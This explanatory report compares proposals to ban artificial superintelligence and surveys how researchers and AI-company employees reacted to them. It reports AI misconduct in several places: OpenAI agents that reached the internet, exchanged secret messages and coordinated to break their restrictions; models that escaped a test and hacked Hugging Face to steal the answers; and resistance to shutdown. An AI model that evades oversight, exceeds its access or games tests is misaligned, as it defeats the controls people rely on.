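# Industry and expert reactions to proposals to ban superintelligence

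## What do the proposals to ban superintelligence say?

Artificial superintelligence means AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Since October 2025, campaigners and legislators have proposed three texts that would forbid building it. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, launched its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. Researchers, AI companies, their employees, trade associations and policy groups have since taken positions on one or more of these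 texts, and much of their disagreement is about the wording.

### Terms

Superintelligence is at the upper end of a loose scale, above artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks. People disagree about whether AGI exists yet. Sexton's *What is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity?* (2025), a memo for the think tank Third Way, noted that some experts believed it did. OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day that Sanders and Casar announced their bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) still treats both AGI and superintelligence as theoretical. The question has legal consequences because a ban on AI that matches humans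 would cover AGI, while a ban only on AI that exceeds them would not.

A frontier system is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, so a model that led the field two years ago may no longer qualify. Legislators who want a fixed threshold can use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The US bill sets the threshold at 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would reach it in less than twelve days. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, according to the legislation tracker CongressDocket.

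Prohibitions, pauses and licences are different legal instruments. A prohibition forbids a class of system, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. A pause stops work temporarily, with the expectation that it will resume once rules or safeguards are in place. A licence allows only approved developers to do the work. All three bind developers, unlike the voluntary guidance that other members of Congress prefer. On the same day as Sanders and Casar's announcement, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams pointed out that organisations could ignore the guidelines.

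### The Statement on Superintelligence

In a single sentence, the statement's signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold: a broad consensus among scientists that developers will proceed "safely and controllably", and strong support from the public. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's account of the launch, defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". Because the system must outperform "all humans", one that beat the average lawyer, chemist and programmer but lost to the best of each would not qualify.

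Because both conditions must hold, neither scientists nor the public could lift the prohibition alone. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a signatory, said scientists would have to find a way to design AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) or malicious use. Signing the statement does not commit people to this demanding reading of "safely".

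The institute released a US poll alongside the statement. In the poll, 64 per cent favoured holding off on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent favoured robust regulation, and 5 per cent were content with the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, made the stronger claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have counted everyone outside the 5 per cent, which would include people who want regulated development as well as people who want none, so the 64 per cent figure is the relevant one for a prohibition.

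The signatories did not specify which scientists count, how large a majority makes a consensus, or how the public would register its consent. They also did not name a country, regulator or penalty. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed, said, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. On his reading, the proposal resembles the rules for new medicines, which stay off the market until their makers have shown that they are safe. The comparison holds for the scientific condition but not for the public one, since a drug company does not need public support to win approval.

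The institute presents the prohibition as compatible with many kinds of AI. Its account of the launch contrasts superintelligence with controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education, and several signatories make the same contrast. The statement works as a petition and has no legal force, so its effect depends on what legislators do with it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

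Sanders and Casar combine a prohibition, a pause and a licensing system in one bill, now numbered S. 5493 in the Senate.

The Sanders bill would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, reports that the bill covers any system that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The wording seems to have shifted during September. The summary that Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, as well as systems that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. By the time the bill was introduced, an Associated Press report published by ABC News,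 *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), gave the test as exceeding human cognitive ability. Dropping "match" would exclude AGI from the general definition. The summary also does not specify whether "human" means an average person, an expert or the best person alive.

Besides superintelligence itself, the ban covers any system with one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, such as the capacity to deceive humans or to modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile opinion article that quotes the text, notes that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system. Deployment includes use inside the developer's own company, so a company could not legally use such a model even if it never released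 it.

The pause applies to "advanced" AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained on 10^25 or more operations. It would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The bill sets no date for either condition. Congress would still have some control over the length of the pause after passing the bill, because the department would need funding to hire staff. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and praised AI's potential for medical breakthroughs.

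Once the pause is over, the department would have to grant a company a charter before it could develop advanced AI or put it on the market, Stan reports. According to Roll Call, firms would submit plans before development and obtain final approval before releasing a system to the public. The permanent ban would remain in force, so a charter would never allow a company to build superintelligence.

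The cabinet-level department would have an advisory board of AI experts. Its staff would monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence that is created. The department would also work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence. The sponsors also want the US to pursue a ban through coordination with allies and export controls.

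Individuals who break the rules would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Reason adds that the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations. Under the usual legal meaning of recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that a developer knew of a serious risk and went ahead, but not that the developer meant to build something illegal.

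The sponsors justify the timing by citing recent incidents, chiefly one at OpenAI. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the 3 September press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says the public learned in July 2026 that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and coordinated to break the restrictions on them. It says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The messages it quotes include "We should obey collective". This is an advocate's account that selects the most alarming lines, and it does not explain what the agents' task was or how they came to write as they did. The sponsors add that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently acknowledged cases of their AI escaping human control and hacking into other companies'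 systems.

Sanders and Casar also present the bill as a way to hold the companies to promises they had already made. The release quotes promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if they could no longer operate their systems safely, as well as a 2023 commitment by Anthropic to pause scaling or delay deployment in comparable circumstances. These promises only partly match the bill, because they depended on the companies' own judgement of their safeguards, whereas the bill's pause would start on enactment regardless of those safeguards.

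The bill has not advanced beyond introduction. In September ABC News said it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse if it has not passed when that Congress ends in early January 2027. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought it might attract Republican support. When asked how the narrower ban would work, he referred back to the Act, so the September text still matters as a model even if it never comes to a vote.

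### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, wrote the British bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic prohibition as a first step toward an international agreement.

The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, in the draft ControlAI published, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police) in their work. The definition makes no comparison with human intelligence. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes essentially the same definition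 from the bill as Sobel introduced it. Sobel used the same reasoning in his speech to Parliament, where he called superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and argued that a sovereign country could not tolerate one.

The draft makes it a crime to develop such a system, or to help others develop one, either intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. Intentionally deploying or operating one is also a crime. Developers charged with intentional development could not defend themselves by showing that they hoped for benefits, followed a voluntary safety code, or did the work as a sideline to other research. The exclusion of voluntary codes matters because AI companies rely on safety policies they write themselves.

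The draft also sets rules for what it calls precursors. Ministers would monitor the supply of computing power and require developers to take precautions against improving certain dangerous AI skills, such as carrying out cyberattacks independently. The draft bans one precursor outright, automated AI research and development, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work of improving AI with little human direction. Anyone who intentionally pursued it would face the same penalties as someone who built a superintelligence. For computing power, the draft sets no threshold like the 10^25 line and leaves the details of monitoring to later regulations.

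For individuals, those penalties are heavier than the American ones, with a maximum of life in prison. An organisation could be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, so a company with a turnover of £10 billion could be fined up to £1 billion. If the offence continued, a court could add a daily fine of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover, or about £1.4 million a day for the same company. The court would also have to order the forfeiture of relevant material, including model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and hardware, and its destruction unless investigators needed it as evidence.

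Individuals who take part in an organisation's offence would also be liable, unless they showed that they did not intend to contribute, could not reasonably have known that they were contributing, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The draft would require ministers, within six months, to set up protections for whistle-blowers and a scheme for reporting accidents without fear of prosecution.

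The Home Secretary would be responsible for enforcement and could delegate it to another public body. The draft sets no date or condition on which the prohibition would lapse, and it offers no licence. The closest it comes to a pause is an emergency direction. The Home Secretary could use one to order a particular developer to stop an activity for up to six months at a time if one of its systems approached a dangerous level in a precursor skill. Work done wholly outside the United Kingdom would not be an offence, but the Home Secretary would have to seek a global prohibition and help to convene ministerial meetings at least twice a year.

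Sobel introduced the text as a private member's bill, which a backbencher brings in without government sponsorship. Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely become law, because parliamentary time is short and they usually lack government support. Sobel's bill is still at an early stage. If passed, it would take effect three months after royal assent.

### Where the texts differ

| Proposal | What it would ban | For how long | What ends it | Who enforces it |
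|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks | Until both conditions hold | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus strong public support | Not specified |
| US bill: prohibition | Superintelligence, and systems with a precursor characteristic | Permanently | Only repeal | Department of Artificial Intelligence |
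| US bill: pause | Development of systems at or above 10^25 training operations | Temporarily | A fully staffed department with rules in place; charters follow | The same department, once it exists |
| UK bill | AI able to defeat the state's authorities, and automated AI research | Indefinitely | Only repeal | Home Secretary |

The definitions would classify the same system differently. Suppose a company built an AI that was extraordinarily good at breaking into computer networks but unexceptional at everything else. It would not be a superintelligence under the statement, which requires superiority at most cognitive tasks. It would be one under the British draft if its hacking could cripple the police or the armed forces badly enough to endanger national security. In the United States, the company would probably break the precursor rules before anyone had to decide whether the system could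 disempower humanity.

All the definitions are based on what a system could do, whether or not it has done any harm, because proponents fear that by the time a superintelligence had caused harm, nobody would be able to stop it. Under these definitions, officials or courts would have to judge capabilities that the system had never displayed.

The proposals differ most over superintelligence that people could control. Signatories of the statement would allow it once scientists agreed and the public consented. When Sanders announced the US bill, he spoke of banning "systems that humanity cannot fully control", which suggests that he would also allow controllable ones. But the bill's general definition contains no test of control. A system that outperformed humans in most domains would stay illegal even if people could fully control it, and a developer with a perfect safety record could only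 ask Congress to change the law.

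## Which AI researchers support a ban, and on what grounds?

Three of the most prominent AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems. Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The prohibition would last until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe and the public accepts it, which is a weaker demand than a permanent ban. Academic support for the US and British bills is much harder to document.

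### Who has endorsed which text

Explaining his signature at the launch, Bengio said frontier systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks "within just a few years". Before that happens, he wants scientists to work out how to make such systems safe and the public to have a much stronger say. Hardin lists Hinton among the signatories but includes no comment from him.

Most of the other famous people on the list are from outside AI. They include a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Besides Hinton, the Nobel laureates the institute names are two physicists, an economist and a disarmament campaigner. Their backing is evidence that support for a ban crosses political lines, but it adds little to the technical case.

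Counts of the signatories vary because the list kept growing. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) counted hundreds of public figures on launch day. Early totals ranged from more than 1,500 (BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*) to more than 2,000 (The Daily Beast). The public could also sign, and the total later reached tens of thousands. None of these figures counts AI researchers separately.

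The signatories may also have had different systems in mind. The institute's press release sets the threshold at outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The organisers' preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* describes systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". An AI that beat every human at two thirds of such tasks would meet only the first description.

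Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that company employees and "experts" had signed on in support of the US bill. The only two supporters named in the article work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Sanders appealed to the wider profession when he introduced the bill, saying, according to Reason, "Scientists have been clear: AI is an existential threat to humanity". Many scientists have said something similar, but that does not amount to endorsing the bill, because a scientist can accept the threat and still think the bill is a poor remedy.

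Supporters of the bill also cite Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition to Congress with 271 signatures, credits him with saying that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that proof that a system is superintelligent may come too late to act on. Both remarks support legislating early, but they don't amount to an endorsement of this bill. His book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) takes a stronger position than the statement in one respect, arguing that humans can never fully control a superintelligence. If so, the scientific consensus that the signatories are waiting for would never come.

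The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with extinction risk from AI, takes an equally hard line. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, argued for a ban at Yale's Buckley Institute in April 2026, according to *AI Safety Expert Argues Superintelligence Should be Banned* (Owens Pierre, 2026). The institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, defend state intervention in *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that governments should not ban technologies lightly, but think that superintelligence "easily clears any reasonable bar". They cite chemical weapons as a precedent, and point out that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. They discuss stopping AI research and development, which is a broader measure than anything in the statement.

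### The argument for a ban

Supporters of a ban start from the claim that nobody knows how to control a system more capable than its makers. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI system until it scores well in training, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They cannot tell from those numbers what the system will do in a new situation. Tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of, and a very capable system might recognise that it was being tested. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, said that building superintelligence under competitive pressure with "anything like our current level of understanding" would be insane.

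Recent incidents give this premise some support. If OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice that its agents had found a way onto the internet, as Sanders says, then a leading company can lose track of systems much weaker than a superintelligence. The incident does not show that control is impossible, since the company eventually noticed. Its relevance to superintelligence depends on how fast methods of control improve compared with the systems themselves.

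The next premise is that a failure could be irreversible. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former British Defence Secretary who signed the statement, writes that a nuclear weapon is an instrument that cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down, whereas he expects a superintelligence to be capable of all three. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its accidents. This works for aircraft because the people who investigate a crash are still in charge of aviation afterwards. If humans lost control of a superintelligence in its first serious accident, nobody could apply the lesson.

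A moderate risk also grows when several developers take it. If five companies each built a superintelligence, and each project had an independent 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵). The true figure would be somewhat lower, because real projects would share methods and therefore mistakes. But a careful company still could not protect the world from a careless one, which is a reason to prefer a law to voluntary restraint.

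Supporters also argue that people can have most of the benefits of AI without taking this risk. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, distinguishes powerful tools for science, medicine and productivity from "smarter-than-human AI that is designed to replace people". The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary". Bengio, though a signatory, seems to regard it as a possible goal. He says that advances in frontier AI could help solve major global challenges, and he asks what scientists must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence".

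The argument for a ban is weakest where it relies on narrower tools as a substitute for superintelligence. The line between a tool and a general system is hard to draw when one chatbot can write software, translate contracts and answer medical questions. And if a superintelligence could cure diseases that narrower tools could not, a long delay would lead to preventable deaths. Supporters have to acknowledge that possibility, but they can still favour a ban if they think the risk of an irreversible failure is large enough.

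The signatories want to reverse the usual burden of proof for superintelligence. Under ordinary law, a company may build a new kind of software unless somebody shows that it breaks a rule. Under their proposal, developing superintelligence would be illegal until there was good evidence that it was safe. The two approaches differ only when the evidence is inconclusive, as supporters think it is now.

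Browne illustrates the burden with the first atomic test in 1945. Some of the physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. By contrast, he says, today's AI scientists report that no technical means of control is in sight. The physicists could calculate the risk from a well-tested theory. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave, which is why the burden would be so heavy. Critics can object that developers could never meet such a standard, so a conditional prohibition would be permanent in practice, while supporters see the missing theory as a reason to wait.

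Russell adds that, by the developers' own account, superintelligence has "a significant chance" of wiping out humanity. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They acknowledged the risk but carried on building frontier systems, so a signature on the 2023 statement is not evidence of support for a ban.

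### Is the statement really a ban?

Russell said that the 2025 statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Although the statement calls for a "prohibition", his description makes sense as a comment on how the prohibition would end. A moratorium usually runs for a fixed time. In March 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute circulated a letter calling for a six-month halt to AI training, which Silicon Valley ignored, according to Semafor. The 2025 statement sets no end date. Developers could help to end the prohibition by solving the safety problem and persuading other scientists that they had done so, but they would also need public support, which Russell's description leaves out.

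Until then, companies could not legally build superintelligence, just as under any other ban. Russell is right that the statement is meant to secure safety measures, but he understates its immediate effect.

Read strictly, the statement allows a permanent ban, because the signatories ask that the prohibition be "not lifted before" both conditions hold but do not promise to lift it afterwards. Leaving this question open helped broaden the coalition. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who considers superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous, could therefore sign the same statement as Bengio.

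Russell's description is closest to the US bill's charter system for advanced AI, under which companies would carry the burden of proof. It does not fit the bill's permanent ban, which would apply even to a system that every scientist in the field considered safe. It also differs from the pause that comes first, which could end before anybody had learned how to control these systems.

The British bill is a harder case because it defines superintelligence by the ability to defeat the state's authorities. A system that met Bengio's standard of being "fundamentally incapable of harming people" might fall outside that definition. Much would depend on whether a court considered only what the system could do with its safeguards working or also what it could do if they failed.

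Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a call for a conditional ban whose details others would have to write. Signing it does not mean that they support 20-year prison sentences or a pause at 10^25 training operations.

### Researchers who reject the case

The best-known academic critics made their arguments before October 2025, in response to warnings about extinction or to the six-month pause. Their objections are relevant to the premises of a ban, but the critics were not judging the three texts.

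Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but disagrees with both of them about how dangerous AI is. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that he did not sign the 2023 statement on extinction risk. That June, he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, on whether AI research poses an existential threat. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67 per cent of the audience thought before the debate that it did.

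LeCun argues that language models lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and a real understanding of the physical world, so superintelligence would require designs that nobody has invented. He has compared regulating it now to regulating transatlantic jet travel in 1925. Engineers made jet engines reliable by building them, watching them fail and refining them, and he expects AI to become safe the same way.

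Supporters of a ban would reply that a jet engine can fail on a test stand without endangering anyone outside the building, and that no equivalent test exists for a superintelligence. Recent progress also casts doubt on LeCun's view that the technology is far off. According to Reason, the evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster progress on such tasks does not prove that current designs lead to superintelligence, but it makes it riskier to assume a long wait. If LeCun is right, a ban on superintelligence alone would impose little burden for years, because nobody could build one. The burden would come from the rules on precursors and training compute, which affect systems much closer to today's.

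Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford, joined LeCun in April 2023 to argue against the six-month pause. He said that only governments could make every team stop, and he thought they would harm competition and set a bad precedent by halting technologies they did not understand. This objection is about the competence of governments, not the danger of superintelligence. It does not depend on the length of the pause, so it would apply at least as strongly to a permanent ban.

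Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University offer a more developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, because organisations need time to adopt it. They distinguish a system's capability from its power to change the world around it, and think people can keep control by limiting that power. They doubt that governments could keep powerful AI out of circulation, and worry that trying would concentrate the technology in a few hands and leave society more fragile. They prefer resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage from AI whoever builds or misuses it.

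Their distinction is useful, but it assumes that AI systems have only the access people give them. The OpenAI agents that Sanders describes obtained internet access that nobody intended them to have. Resilience also requires society to survive its early failures and learn from them, which it could not do if the irreversibility premise is correct.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation and a former government adviser on AI, debated the 2025 statement with Tegmark, who defended it, on a podcast hosted by Shapira in November 2025. Ball had called the statement counterproductive and silly, and had said that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign". He has a point, because people who endorse the US bill have to accept prison sentences, a new federal department and a compute threshold, none of which the statement's signatories had to consider.

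Ball's broader objection is to regulating early. He argues that rules create institutions and habits that are difficult to undo, so premature regulation could bring about the outcomes it was meant to prevent. He thinks democratic governments should respond to problems once they have taken shape. His example is that nobody yet knows how future systems will keep learning after their release. They might hold more information in working memory or update their own weights, and each method would call for different rules. Ball does support some regulation, including SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety practices, but he opposed SB 1047, an earlier state safety bill from 2024. He also finds it "very troubling" that nobody has described an attractive and stable society after superintelligence.

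Yampolskiy's warning that proof may come too late is a direct answer to Ball. The two would probably agree that rules written after a problem appears will fit it better, but they disagree about whether the early problems will be small enough to learn from. Ball's approach would give legislators better information and let them avoid banning useful systems if AI causes a series of limited accidents first, but it would leave them unable to act if the first unmistakable evidence is a system that nobody can stop.

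### How representative are the signatories?

Tegmark said at the launch that "experts want to ban it". The poll that the institute released with the statement cannot support that claim because it surveyed 2,000 US adults, not AI researchers (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The list of signatories cannot support it either, because nobody knows how many researchers read the statement and decided not to sign.

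Surveys of researchers are a better guide, though the two most relevant ones predate all three proposals and neither included a question about banning superintelligence. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, about 15 per cent of those they contacted. The respondents' median estimate of the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity was 5 per cent. The median was 10 per cent when the question specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause.

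In the same survey, researchers said what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 38 per cent faster progress. Slowing down is a much milder step than a ban, yet nearly two thirds preferred the current speed or a faster one, even though the typical respondent saw some chance of catastrophe. The researchers answered in 2023, and their views may have changed as AI systems improved.

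The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, came closer to the question of a ban when it surveyed 475 people, about two thirds of them academics, for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Some 70 per cent opposed halting research aimed at AGI until there were mechanisms to ensure full safety and control. That proposal resembles the scientific condition in the Statement on Superintelligence, but it applied to AI that matches humans and would have stopped research as well as development. Some of the 70 per cent might accept a ban that began at a higher level of capability.

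## What have employees of AI companies said?

Some current employees of AI companies support a legal ban on superintelligence, and two of them have explained why in the press. A much larger group of more than 1,300 people has asked only for a way to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Others have resigned, or have stayed and said publicly that the technology they work on could kill everyone. Sanders and Casar have used such warnings to argue for their bill, although most of the people who gave these warnings were asking for something else.

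### Employees who endorsed the US bill

When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on 23 September 2026, the Associated Press obtained a statement in which current employees of AI companies supported it. The agency named two of them in its report, which Fortune published as *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, said that superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Someone could accept this argument about the stakes and still think a good outcome more likely than a bad one. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for his employer, is more pessimistic and thinks that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity".

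Scholz said that a ban on developing superintelligence would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". That wording would fit a conditional ban, like the one in the October 2025 statement, at least as well as the permanent ban in the bill. In the remarks the agency quoted, neither employee discussed the prison sentences, the precursor rules or the pause at 10^25 training operations, so their endorsements are better evidence that they support a ban in principle than that they support the details of this one.

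Both had signed the employees' letter on pacing AI development two months earlier, according to *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the signatory list posted by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). Scholz commented there that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophic risks "much more likely". Signing the letter is compatible with supporting a ban, since enforcing a ban would require many of the same tools for checking what companies were doing. At least some of the letter's signatories therefore want a ban, but the list does not show how many.

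It is also unclear how many AI company employees signed the October 2025 statement. AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories in total, and some may well be company employees, but neither the newsletter nor the early press reports counted employees separately.

### The letter on pacing AI development

Employees of several competing companies published the letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test's answers. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

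The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories write that AI could bring "a dramatically better future", but that this is not guaranteed. They say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and they see "a real risk" that capabilities will then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Society, they write, "may need the option to buy time". They argue that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow the whole field deliberately. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

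This falls a long way short of a ban, because a government could do everything the signatories ask and still allow superintelligence. They do not ask anyone to slow down now or describe a system that nobody may build, and they leave open whether anyone should ever use the tools. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Sanders went further within weeks, telling the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in August to "Pause AI development" (Axios, *Sanders calls for AI development pause*).

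The letter and the legislation overlap most in their concern with automated AI research. The British draft would make such research a crime, and Casar's proposed "skinny bill" would ban recursive self-improvement. The letter's signatories want to be able to control the speed of this research, which implies that some of it will go ahead.

Someone who opposes a ban can still sign the letter. Dean Ball, who had called the 2025 statement silly, was head of strategic futures at OpenAI by the time he signed the letter. He said he did not know whether or when it might be necessary to slow AI development, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for doing so.

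Other signatories' views varied widely. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Such a ban would be broader than any of the three proposals, but Carroll described it as an option to prepare for and did not call for it immediately. David Clyde, who trains models at OpenAI, feared every path without "a near-future negotiated slowdown". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good if governments attempted it carelessly, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping" and looked forward to a galaxy with many superintelligences.

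Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants AI development stopped, criticised the letter for understating the danger. In passages quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, he compares AI to a bridge whose engineers disagree about whether its chance of collapsing is small or very large. He argues that the authorities would close such a bridge at once, and that nobody would introduce it by praising the better commutes it might bring. He also objects to the phrase "emerging risks", which readers could take to mean recent hacking incidents when signatories meant the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous but thinks this was deliberate and correct, because it let people with different views sign. The ambiguity probably increased the number of signatures, but it also makes them harder to interpret.

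### Who signed the letter

The copy of the list from 28 July has 1,134 names, including 533 Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The rest are from smaller developers and a few other technology companies. The total was 1,224 when Mowshowitz wrote about the letter the next day, and Willison later put it at 1,324. Mowshowitz noted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was conspicuously missing.

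Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces, compared the signatures with each company's employee count on LinkedIn on the day of publication.

| Company | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatories | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google / DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| All three | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

These shares are rough. Trask counted signatories by searching the letter's web page for company names, which could count a signatory twice if the company's name also appeared in a comment. The Google signatories include people from outside DeepMind, such as a security officer in Google's cloud business, but the headcount appears to be DeepMind's alone, so the share of DeepMind staff who signed is probably lower than 1.9 per cent.

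The share of the whole workforce that signed is also a poor measure of opinion among the people who build the models. Sales staff and recruiters signed as well as researchers, but many of the signatories are senior technical staff. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders, and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz points out that far more than 4 per cent of the best-known people signed. The organisers may have concentrated on senior staff, so their prominence on the list does not prove that they are more worried than junior staff.

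More than nine in ten employees had not signed on the first day. Some will have disagreed with the letter, but others had not seen it, avoided petitions in general or thought it too weak. The figures therefore give a minimum for support among staff but don't show how many were opposed.

### Resignations and public warnings

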